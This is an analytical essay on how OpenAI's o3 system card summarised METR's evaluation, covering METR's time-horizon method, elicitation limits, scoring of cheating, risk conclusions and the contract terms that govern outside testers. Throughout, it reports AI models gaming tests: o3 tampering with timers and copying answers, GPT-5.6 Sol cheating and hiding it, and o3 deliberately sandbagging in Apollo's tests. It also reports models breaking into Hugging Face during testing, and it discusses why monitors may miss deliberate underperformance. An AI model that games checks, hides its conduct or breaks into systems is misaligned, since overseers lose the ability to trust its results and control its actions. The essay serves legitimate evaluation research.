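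In its June post, METR itself described the cheating it had observed as overt and relatively benign. o3 had interfered with timers and copied answers inside a test, often while writing down its plan, and had made little effort to hide it. METR took a similar view of GPT-5.6 Sol a year later, after finding that it cheated at a higher rate than any other publicly tested model. According to The Decoder, METR found it reassuring that the bad behavior was so obvious, because this meant testers would also catch more serious problems. The same article reports that the model had tried to hide what it had done.

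## How capable did METR find the models, and could the figure have been too low?

METR estimated that o3 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks about an hour and a half long, and that o4-mini had the same chance on tasks about an hour and a quarter long. OpenAI gives both figures in the system card, but reduces METR's warning that they might be too low to a general remark about tests of its models.

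### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR had published its method four weeks before the release, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The method starts by timing people on the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and took each task's length from the successful ones. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks. The 170 tasks range from one second to 30 hours. In a three-second task, the person identifies which of four files is a shell script. In a 56-minute task, they work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program to do it. In an eight-hour task, they make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

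Next, the model attempts every task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Some tasks are scored on a scale, so METR sets a pass mark for them at roughly human level. To pass a RE-Bench task, which METR counts as eight hours long, the model has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

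p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the model's results most probable. It gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so a family of four counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

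Suppose a model has a horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, a value chosen here for illustration. Each doubling then multiplies the odds of success by e^−0.6, or about 0.55.

| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 45 minutes | 1.8 to 1 | 65% |
| 90 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 hours | 0.55 to 1 | 35% |
| 6 hours | 0.3 to 1 | 23% |

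The first row gives the model's 80% horizon, which is a fifth of its 50% horizon. This gap is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Someone who needs a model to work reliably should therefore expect it to handle much shorter tasks than the 50% figure suggests.

A model's chance of success varies from task to task, even among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. METR's regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

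The human times also come from people who are new to the task. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. METR designed its test tasks to need less background knowledge, so the gap is probably smaller on those tasks. But a 90-minute task is still closer to 90 minutes of work for a freelancer new to the project than for an experienced employee.

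A few tasks can shift the whole curve. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, yet METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. The model solved no tasks between two and four hours long, and those failures pulled the estimate down.

METR's formula also assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI models as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes, but that difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. Advancing from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than advancing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The step from o1's 40 minutes to o3's 90 is in a range where difficulty rises,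 so it represents more progress than the same ratio would between 2 and 30 minutes. The 18 minutes in the example is between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small change in a model's success rate can change its 80% horizon a lot.

### What OpenAI reported

According to OpenAI, METR found that the models were more capable than other public models and exceeded METR's projections from earlier trends. A rough check supports the claim about projections. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, and they gave o1, released in December 2024, a horizon of 39 minutes. At that pace, a model released in mid-April 2025 would have a horizon of about an hour. A later revision of their paper includes o3 and places it further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain.

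OpenAI also warns that METR used an updated test suite, so the results are "not directly comparable with previous work by METR". This seems to contradict the claim about projections, which is a comparison with previous work. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, explained in an online comment that METR had also run o3 and o4-mini on the older tasks to place them on its trend line, and had retested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the updated ones. The updates were mostly newer tasks, clearer instructions and bug fixes. Each of METR's own comparisons therefore used the same tasks, but a reader can't directly compare the card's 90 minutes with the 59 minutes that METR had published for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

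OpenAI's text gives no margin of error for either horizon, although it explains how OpenAI calculated the intervals for its own tests. In a January update, METR (2026) estimates o3's horizon at 94 minutes on the original tasks, with a wide 95% interval of 48 to 165 minutes. METR calculates such intervals by drawing random samples of its task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve to each one.

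It is more certain that o3 was ahead of other public models than that its time horizon was 90 minutes. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI models, all the models' time horizons would rise together and their order would change little. For the same reason, Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in the trend than in any one model's horizon.

### What is left of METR's warning

TechCrunch quotes METR as warning that, in its evaluation of o3, it "only tested the model with simple agent scaffolds", and that it expected higher performance was "possible with more elicitation effort". The result is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

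Section 3.9.1 of the system card doesn't describe how METR ran the models or report that METR expected better results from more work. The closest it comes is listing "accounting for known elicitation gaps" among the things that "may be important for robust safety assurances". That phrase describes what good assurance requires in general. A specialist might guess from it that METR's evaluation had such a gap, but a reader new to the term would learn nothing about o3's score.

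A better match comes two pages later, in section 4.1, which introduces OpenAI's own tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI writes there that evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities", and that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out behavior that neither its own tests nor those of its "third-party partners" had shown. The card therefore includes METR's third caution in a more general form, since this passage covers METR's evaluation, says that capabilities could be higher than measured, and mentions scaffolds.

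The general lower-bound warning doesn't indicate how far the models' true capability might exceed the measured result. Every capability test gives a lower bound, but one bound can be much closer to the truth than another. In the same paragraph, OpenAI says that it used specially trained versions of the models, as well as scaffolds and prompts, to get its own results, but it doesn't mention there that METR had worked with much less. OpenAI repeats the warning for its hacking tests and for a set of freelance programming jobs, each time beginning "As always", so readers may well take it as standard wording and skip it.

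The appendix on Apollo Research is more informative. For its sabotage tests, Apollo reported each model's best score from up to five runs. Some runs and results were missing, so it called its assessment "a conservative lower bound" on the models' true capabilities. A best score tends to rise with the number of tries. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent runs, but only a 30% chance in one. Readers of the appendix learn what was missing and why that probably made the scores too low. Readers of section 3.9.1 would have learned the same about METR's evaluation if the section had included METR's two sentences.

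### Was 90 minutes too low?

METR has measured o3 several times since April 2025, and most of the results are higher than the one in the card.

| Published | Tasks | Testing software | o3's 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card, April 2025 | Updated set | – | About 90 minutes | – |
| Later revision of the March 2025 paper | 170 | – | About 110 minutes | – |
| January 2026 | 170 | Vivaria | 94 minutes | 48–165 |
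| January 2026 | 170 | Inspect | 78 minutes | 39–150 |
| January 2026 | 228 | Vivaria | 116 minutes | 72–192 |
| January 2026 | 228 | Inspect | 121 minutes | 74–201 |

The last row is METR's main figure for o3 in its January update. It is a third higher than the system card's 90 minutes, but its interval includes 90 minutes, so the two results are compatible. METR attributes the changes between its old and new estimates mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15, and revised others that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. The two figures may also come from different versions of o3, since METR tested earlier checkpoints for the card and could have used the public model for the update.

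In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves (METR, 2026). The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier models, so it probably changes o3's figure only a little.

These results suggest that 90 minutes was, if anything, slightly low. But they don't test METR's warning, because METR's January update describes new tasks and testing software but no extra effort to get the best out of o3. The closest test is the comparison between Vivaria, METR's own testing software, and Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's. On the original tasks, o3 scored significantly better with Vivaria, which METR took as evidence that o3 was somewhat sensitive to scaffolds and prompts. On the larger set, the difference in horizon almost disappeared. Both setups were fairly plain, so the comparison can't show what o3 would have achieved with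 a scaffold built to suit it.

In an earlier METR paper, Kwa and colleagues tested most models with a basic scaffold that runs one command at a time, shows the model the result, and repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its limit. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks improving the setup for each of two models, o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other models in the paper's first round of results got the same scaffolds with minor changes at most. Kwa and colleagues called their results "a reasonable lower bound" and wrote that proper elicitation can make a very large difference.

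o3 may have needed less of this help than o1 did. Much of METR's work on o1 addressed the model's trouble using tools and acting on the results, and OpenAI reports that o3 and o4-mini used tools and followed instructions better than earlier models. A simple scaffold may therefore have lowered o3's score less than o1's, so the large improvement METR got from o1 isn't a reliable guide to how much better o3 could have done.

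METR's limit on the length of each attempt could also have held o3 back. According to Sato, METR had set the limit at 2 million tokens so that it would not be a bottleneck. He mostly didn't expect a larger budget to improve performance, because earlier agents had stopped improving well before 2 million tokens, but he acknowledged that the limit might be out of date. Kwa and colleagues found the same plateau in most of the models they studied, but their data on this don't include o3 or o4-mini. Those two may have been different, since OpenAI attributes their better hacking scores partly to their ability to use long runs. By November 2025, METR was allowing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt.

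Users can also give a model several attempts at a task. METR's horizon is based on the success rate of single attempts, while OpenAI counted a hacking challenge as solved if o3 succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. More attempts would have been affordable on METR's tasks too. Kwa and colleagues estimated that over 80% of successful runs by the models in their study cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged. Extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds and someone can recognize the successful attempt.

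Some sources of error make the horizon too high. METR found that a single person's time on a task can easily be off by a factor of two or three. The longest tasks in a collection are likely to be those whose length METR has overestimated, which raises the horizons of the strongest models. The effect is largest for models that can do nearly everything in the collection, and o3 was not close to doing so. Kwa and colleagues describe an error in the opposite direction. They discarded failed human attempts, so a hard task that only the fastest people finished appears shorter than it should, and a model that solves it gets too little credit.

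Better elicitation could lower a model's 50% horizon. METR took its results for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours, and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The horizon fell to 9 hours. Without the failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was much steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A tester who fixed only o3's careless mistakes on short tasks might therefore have reported a lower 50% horizon for a more capable agent. METR's expectation of higher performance is more likely to hold for success rates than for the 50% horizon.

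If a better scaffold would have doubled o3's horizon to three hours, METR's figure understated the model's capability by about seven months of progress at the pace METR measured from 2019 to 2025, or about three months at the faster pace it found for models since 2024. No one has published a test that would show whether the figure was too low by that much.

### How cheating changes the estimate

OpenAI doesn't explain how scoring successful reward hacks as zero affects the time horizon, or give the figure METR would have obtained by scoring them differently.

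Suppose a model attempts an eight-hour task ten times. It succeeds without cheating in three runs, fails in four and cheats in the other three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 60%. If the tester discards the runs with cheating, the rate is three out of seven, or 43%.

It isn't clear how to score runs in which the model cheated, because they don't show whether it could have done the work honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them assumes that it would have done as well in them as in the other runs, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. METR's usual method assumes that it would have failed every time, which avoids exaggerating the model's ability but may understate it.

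The choice matters more for the horizon than o3's overall cheating rate of about 1% suggests, because o3 cheated most on RE-Bench. The seven RE-Bench tasks made up about half of the original collection's 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so they strongly influence the long end of the curve. o3's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also largest on these tasks. In the revised paper by Kwa and colleagues, o3's average success rate on RE-Bench is 40%, compared with 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while on HCAST the rates are 65% and 58%.

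These few tasks can change the estimate a lot. When METR removed its public tasks, which include all of RE-Bench, from its estimate for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR thought the RE-Bench scores were legitimate in that case.

By June 2026, the treatment of cheating could determine the whole result. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR published three estimates of its horizon:

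| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of runs. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide interval. METR also considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, so only the first estimate is within the range they can reliably measure.

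Because METR trusted none of these figures, it judged the model's ability from other test scores OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It also noted that a scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording can influence how often a model cheats, so a tester's choices can affect the horizon before anyone decides how to score the runs.

Counting cheating as failure probably lowered o3's estimate much less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, because o3's time horizon was well within the range of METR's tasks and it cheated less often. But OpenAI's system card reports only the estimate scored this way, so readers can't tell how much the scoring might have understated o3's ability.

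## What did each document conclude about risk?

According to OpenAI, METR does not think its results indicate that o3 "poses significant catastrophic risks", but believes they show the importance of more robust and comprehensive evaluation. OpenAI's wording of this warning is milder than the METR statements quoted in the press. The Decoder also reports that METR did not regard o3's cheating as enough evidence to call the model inherently dangerous.

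The conclusion is only that there was no indication of a risk, which is weaker than concluding that the risk is absent. How much weaker depends on how likely the tests were to reveal the risk if it existed. OpenAI also gives this conclusion only for o3 and offers no equivalent for o4-mini.

OpenAI's system card doesn't explain what METR would count as a significant catastrophic risk. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months later, METR said it was watching for AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster, and for AI that can avoid being shut down and get the resources it needs to run independently of people. If METR had similar dangers in mind in April, it meant that its tests gave no sign that o3 was close to either.

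METR may not have based its judgment mainly on its tests. When it evaluated GPT-4.5 in February 2025, METR thought large risks were unlikely, but wrote that this belief came primarily from its general understanding of what such models can and can't do. The test results were consistent with that belief. OpenAI presents the o3 conclusion as one about METR's results, and its system card doesn't show how much background knowledge contributed.

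### Is testing before release enough?

The Decoder quotes METR as saying that pre-deployment capability testing in general is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". METR had argued for this view in January 2025, three months before o3's release.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts AI with products such as cars and toys. A manufacturer crash-tests a car before selling it because the main danger is to the people who will use it. A powerful AI model can endanger the public before its developer releases it. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue its own goals while working on the company's computers. A test just before release comes too late for all of these. METR still considered such tests probably necessary, but wanted developers to test earlier as well and to forecast what their next models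 could do. It also called for better security and monitoring inside the companies, more disclosure, and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

OpenAI's summary includes part of this argument. It states that evaluations of a fully trained model, like METR's, allow third parties to give only "limited safety assurances", and suggests testing models during development and checking for sandbagging.

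METR's "not sufficient" is stronger than OpenAI's "limited" because it means that a developer must do something else as well, while "limited" leaves open whether the assurance is good enough. OpenAI adds that the extra tests "may be important", but that wording doesn't commit anyone to running them.

The two sentences also differ in whose testing they cover. OpenAI's is about what third parties can promise, so a reader could think the problem is that outside evaluators get late and limited access. METR's covers all capability testing before release, including the tests OpenAI ran itself and used to decide that o3 was safe to launch. OpenAI's suggested remedies are all better ways of evaluating a model, whereas METR's in January included security and openness. The Decoder reports that METR also called for more transparency about model development in its comments on o3, a request that does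 not appear in OpenAI's summary.

OpenAI therefore kept the point in a weaker form. Events have since supported METR's version. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing. Passing the test would not have undone the break-in. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) cites the breach as evidence that some of the most dangerous behavior can appear during pre-release testing.

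METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying how AI systems behave inside the companies that build them. METR wants to analyze internal incidents, assess whether a company's AI agents could do serious harm undetected, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI development.

### Why METR could not rule out sandbagging

OpenAI writes that METR's findings "make salient the possibility" of sandbagging. o3 broke the intended rules to get a higher score, so it was responding to the test as well as to the task. A model with a reason to score lower might also break the rules to do so.

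Deliberate failure is much harder to spot than cheating. When o3 replaced a timing function, it left altered code and an implausibly fast result. A model that fails on purpose can write a program with an ordinary bug or give up early. If a model fails 50 of 100 attempts, 20 of them deliberately, a tester who can't tell which failures were deliberate will conclude that it succeeds half the time, when it could have succeeded in 70% of the attempts.

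OpenAI reports that METR found no apparent sandbagging in o3's outputs, but warns that sandbagging "wouldn't necessarily be detectable there". The warning matters because finding no sandbagging is weak evidence if the test would usually miss it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging. Finding none would lower that chance to about 1% if the test catches sandbagging 90% of the time, but only to about 9% if the test catches it 10% of the time. No one has published a detection rate for METR's evaluation of o3.

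The card contains evidence that o3 was able to sandbag. Apollo Research reports in an appendix that both o3 and o4-mini sandbagged in a test for this behavior when their instructions gave them a goal, and that o3 sometimes did so without one. Apollo ran each of these tests at least 100 times per model. These results don't contradict METR, because a model may sandbag when it has a reason to and still try its best on an ordinary programming task. But they mean that the possibility OpenAI raised in its summary of METR's work was a real one for o3.

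OpenAI's remark that reliable detection will probably require access to a model's internal reasoning applies to sandbagging as well as reward hacking. GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately. A model that has worked out why it should fail, and how to make the failure look natural, may have written some of that down where a tester can look for it.

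METR also tested how much such reasoning reveals. It gave models questions they could not answer without the clues provided, and checked whether an automated monitor could tell when a model had used a clue. When a model needed to reason in writing to use the clue, its chain of thought almost always contained enough information for the monitor to tell. The method was more reliable for complex reasoning than for simple reasoning. This is encouraging for detecting sandbagging that takes planning, but less so for the simplest kind, such as getting a multiple-choice question wrong, which only requires picking another letter.

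METR still had to trust the developer when it could read a model's reasoning, since its GPT-5 evaluation also relied on OpenAI's checklist answers. Training could also teach a model to hide bad intentions, so METR now proposes to examine whether training suppresses evidence of worse misalignment.

OpenAI has since publicly accepted the value of giving outside groups direct access to a model's chains of thought. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) says that several groups had this access for GPT-5, and that some sandbagging or scheming might be visible only in the chains of thought.

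### Did METR's findings inform OpenAI's decision?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that o3 and o4-mini were below the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the category closest to METR's work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High as an impact equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. That is a much lower threshold than making them ten times faster. METR's conclusion therefore doesn't confirm OpenAI's, because o3 could still have been above High even if METR was right that it posed no significant catastrophic risk.

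OpenAI lists five evaluations as its evidence for this category. None of them is METR's.

| Evaluation | Task | Result in the system card |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineer interview | 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems | Both models near-perfect on the coding problems |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported problems in existing software | 71% for a version of o3 trained not to refuse requests |
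| OpenAI PRs | Reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's own staff | o3 44%, o4-mini 39% |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming jobs worth $500,800 in total | All models earned well below the total |
| PaperBench | Replicate 20 AI research papers from scratch | o3 18%, o4-mini 24% |

For OpenAI PRs, the model gets the code from before an employee's change and a description of what to do. It passes if its version satisfies hidden tests. PaperBench is more open-ended. The model has to understand a paper, write the code for it and run the experiments. A grading scheme divides the work into thousands of small parts.

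OpenAI argued from these results that the models can do well-specified coding tasks but perform poorly on work closer to real research, which suggests they lack the abilities High requires. It noted that its interview questions take about an hour, while real machine learning research takes a month to more than a year. The framework requires OpenAI to choose in advance which scores would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. The system card doesn't give those scores for self-improvement, so readers can't see how far 44% or 18% fell below them.

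METR's main result is consistent with OpenAI's decision. If o3 completes 90-minute tasks half the time, it is a long way from doing a month of research alone, since a working month of 160 hours is more than 100 times as long. The threshold requires only a good assistant, but even one working day is more than five times as long as o3's 90-minute horizon.

Other results from METR would have made the evidence look less one-sided. On PaperBench, o3 scored about five percentage points below the older o1, but METR, whose tasks include AI research engineering, found o3 well ahead of o1. A reader who saw only OpenAI's five evaluations could think that o3 had made little progress on research, since the sign that it had made more is in the earlier section on METR.

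OpenAI may have considered METR's work even though the list doesn't mention it. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group receives a report built on automated tests that OpenAI can repeat for every model. Outside assessments are a second type of evidence, called deep dives, which OpenAI uses to check the automated results when it thinks a model needs deeper testing. The card's list appears to cover only the automated tests. Under the framework, the group is also meant to judge by the "totality of available evidence", which could include METR's findings.

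A more mundane possibility is that OpenAI regarded METR's work as mostly relevant to areas it had just reclassified as research topics. METR's section of the card is headed "Autonomous Capabilities", which would have fit naturally under the old framework's Model Autonomy category. The new framework, dated 15 April, the day before the release, splits that category into three. Only self-improvement still has thresholds that can hold up a release, and the other two became topics for research.

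OpenAI has described the role of outside testers in general terms. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, the company called their work on o3 "an additional layer of validation for key risks". It said in its answers for OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that such results also inform its review of models. In its November 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that independent evaluations such as METR's time horizon supplement those it runs under the framework.

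None of these statements describes what happened with o3. OpenAI's November post does give details for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. Outside reviewers criticized OpenAI's method for estimating how dangerous a malicious user could make the models. OpenAI changed the method and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, but the o3 card has no such record for METR.

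The best clue to whether METR's findings affected the decision to release the models is in the framework's disclosure rules. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for releasing a model, along with any other information about the model that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". The system card introduces the five evaluations as part of the testing OpenAI did to inform its assessment, and does not mention METR in that part. If OpenAI followed its rule, METR's findings were not decisive, though they could still have reassured the people who made the decision.

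The warning about sandbagging doesn't seem to have changed the assessment either. The framework lists sandbagging as a research topic and suggests that OpenAI could either find a way of testing that overcomes it or assume that the model is as capable as a cautious upper estimate. In the part of the card on its own dangerous-capability tests, OpenAI doesn't mention sandbagging or give an upper estimate. It treats its results as a lower bound and judges the models by them.

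METR had never claimed a formal role in release decisions. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to call its early work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude an audit, and explained that no one had formally expected the work to inform such decisions.

### Was OpenAI's summary of the conclusion fair?

There is a good case that OpenAI's system card summarized METR's findings fairly. It used METR's cautious phrasing about what the results indicate, followed it in the same sentence with the call for better evaluation, and explained that METR might have missed sandbagging. It did not claim that METR had declared o3 safe. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that it shows evaluators its summaries before publication, so METR probably had a chance to object to any serious distortion.

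The case against OpenAI's account is that it left out METR's comments about how little time it had for testing and how simple its scaffolds were. Because METR did not find that o3 was dangerous, any reason to think it underestimated the model is also a reason to trust the finding less. These limits would hardly have weakened a finding of danger, since a longer test with better tools was unlikely to make o3 look less capable. Without the comments, a reader who knows METR's reputation might assume that METR investigated as thoroughly as it wanted to.

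The omission probably did not make the conclusion wrong, because o3's measured ability was far enough below a dangerous level to leave room for a sizable error. If better elicitation had doubled o3's time horizon, the model would still have failed half of all three-hour tasks, which is far from automating AI research. But the summary overstates how thorough METR's testing was, and the same wording about a more capable model, tested just as briefly, would give much less reason for confidence.

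## Who could decide what METR published?

OpenAI decided what went into the system card. It probably also had a say in METR's own report, because it reviews and approves what outside testers publish about its unreleased models. METR says OpenAI's reviews of three later reports did not change METR's conclusions, but no source found for this account shows which terms governed the report on o3.

### The contract terms

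OpenAI described its terms for outside assessors in a post on 19 November 2025, seven months after it released o3. Assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for "both confidentiality and factual accuracy". The post ends with what OpenAI calls illustrative excerpts from its contracts, in one version for a "Supplier" and another for a "Researcher".

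A supplier may use its results for non-commercial research and academic publication if it reveals none of OpenAI's confidential information without advance permission. It also needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the supplier discovers by using them. For example, if a tester finds that an unreleased model cheats on a timing test, both the finding and the transcript that shows it are confidential.

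The researcher version is looser. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. A researcher can also publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from a publicly available version of OpenAI's technology. This exception explicitly excludes results from non-public versions.

OpenAI's post gives two purposes for the review, but the excerpts don't limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse approval, so they allow it more control than the practice it describes. Even a check for accuracy could extend to a tester's opinions. For example, if a tester wrote that it had three weeks and that this was too short, OpenAI could use its right of approval to object to the judgment "too short" as well as to correct the number of weeks.

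The supplier version also makes the contract's terms confidential, so a tester that signed it could not simply publish the agreement to show how much freedom it allowed.

### Why the release date matters

The table shows what an assessor would need under each version of the excerpts.

| Results the assessor wants to publish | Supplier version | Researcher version |
|---|---|---|
| From a model OpenAI has not released | Written approval | Written approval |
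| From an unreleased checkpoint of a model that is now public | Written approval | Written approval |
| From the public version | Written approval, if the tests were part of the contracted work | No approval |

Under the researcher version, a tester whose report OpenAI has blocked can wait for the release, repeat the tests on the public model and publish the new results. But people will already be using the model by then. Retesting also doesn't help with a report due on the day of release, as METR's report on o3 was.

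The second row matters for o3 because OpenAI's definition of an unreleased model covers "versions and snapshots", and METR had tested earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini. If terms like these applied, METR still needed OpenAI's approval to publish its results after the release on 16 April. METR's June 2025 post on reward hacking also drew on runs from before the release, so either OpenAI approved that use or METR had less restrictive terms.

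A tester can't repeat some work on the public version of a model. For several later models, METR could read the raw chain of thought, which ordinary users don't see, and OpenAI keeps its right to approve what a tester publishes from it. The same goes for a model that OpenAI decides never to release.

The terms in the excerpts would have affected METR's three cautions about o3 differently. The reward hacking figures came from the outputs of unreleased models, so the terms clearly cover them. The remark about simple scaffolds was mostly about METR's own software, which is public. It is less clear whether the terms cover testing time, because the supplier version protects information about OpenAI's business that a tester learns through the work, and this could include a launch schedule.

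METR treats such dates as sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with evaluation timelines for unreleased models at the most restricted end, along with the models' capabilities and the developer's name. Staff refer to each of these models by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. But once OpenAI had released o3 and printed "15 days" in the system card, there was little left to protect about the length of the evaluation.

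### How OpenAI's review has worked

METR published its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the same day as OpenAI's post about its terms. METR says in a note on independence that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review was meant to protect confidential information and intellectual property, not to approve conclusions about safety or risk. METR says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. It could freely publish the parts that depended only on access that had since become public. This freedom fits the researcher version of the contract better than the supplier version.

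METR repeated nearly all of this in its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In both notes, METR adds that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. For that reason, it asks readers not to treat its evaluations as formal oversight that the public can rely on. It still supports the arrangement as a way to try out third-party evaluation, and thinks developers can reasonably check that a report doesn't reveal technical secrets.

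The Codex-Max report includes the kind of conclusion OpenAI could have blocked. To estimate how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months, METR assumed that OpenAI could have been using similarly capable models internally for 60 days before the release. It then extrapolated to a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. After OpenAI gave it confidential information relevant to this assumption, METR settled on a more cautious upper limit of 20 hours, which it still considered too low to pose the dangers it was assessing. Readers can follow the calculation behind the 13-hour figure, but they have to trust METR that the confidential information justifies the 20-hour limit.

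METR has also described what it removed from its report on GPT-5. In an online comment, Sato lists three kinds of redaction:

- further details and exact wording from the assurance checklist, the questions METR had put to OpenAI
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August 2025

Sato says that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. The redactions make the conclusions harder to check, though, because METR relied partly on OpenAI's answers to the checklist, and part of the basis for its judgment is therefore not public. METR delivered the interim report six days before it published the final one. The missing context might have helped outsiders judge what OpenAI knew about METR's findings when it decided to launch GPT-5.

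All these statements about the review come from METR, and no one outside METR and OpenAI can verify them. But the notes are fairly credible, because in them METR volunteered the fact that most weakens its claim to independence.

METR had much less freedom at first. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was all under non-disclosure agreements, and that METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a process that gave METR more editorial independence than its earlier outside evaluations did. That report covered risks from the companies' internal use of AI, but the GPT-5.6 Sol note shows that in June 2026 OpenAI still had to approve METR's report on a single model.

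### Did OpenAI review the o3 report?

The terms OpenAI disclosed in November 2025 are evidence of its usual practice, but they don't prove what it agreed with METR in April. METR's report on o3 may have had its own note on independence.

Still, OpenAI probably reviewed the report. OpenAI names three publications that it reviewed for confidentiality and accuracy. They include Apollo Research's report on o1, which OpenAI released four months before o3, and METR's report on GPT-5, which came out less than four months after o3. The o3 report isn't among the three, but OpenAI presents them only as examples. It would be odd if OpenAI had reviewed outside reports on the models before and after o3 but not this one.

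METR published its report on the day of the release, and journalists quoted its remarks about the short testing time, the simple scaffolds and the cheating. If OpenAI reviewed the report, it did not keep these three cautions out. This is good evidence that METR could publicly criticize the conditions of its own evaluation. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had anything else removed, because they see only the published text.

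### Payment and access

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, only access and free tokens, which it calls "significant" on its website. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, but says that some decline and that payment never depends on the results. It counts credits for using its models as a form of compensation, so METR does receive compensation by OpenAI's definition.

METR is funded mainly by donations, and refuses any made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. Turning down the companies' money makes METR's work harder. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR must compete with AI companies to hire researchers who can judge increasingly complex safety arguments.

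METR can replace fees with donations, but only OpenAI can give it an unreleased OpenAI model. An evaluator in that position might soften its criticism to keep getting access. There is no sign that METR did so with o3. OpenAI did not visibly punish METR for its criticism either, and three months later gave it access to GPT-5, along with more information than before.

### Why do the two texts differ?

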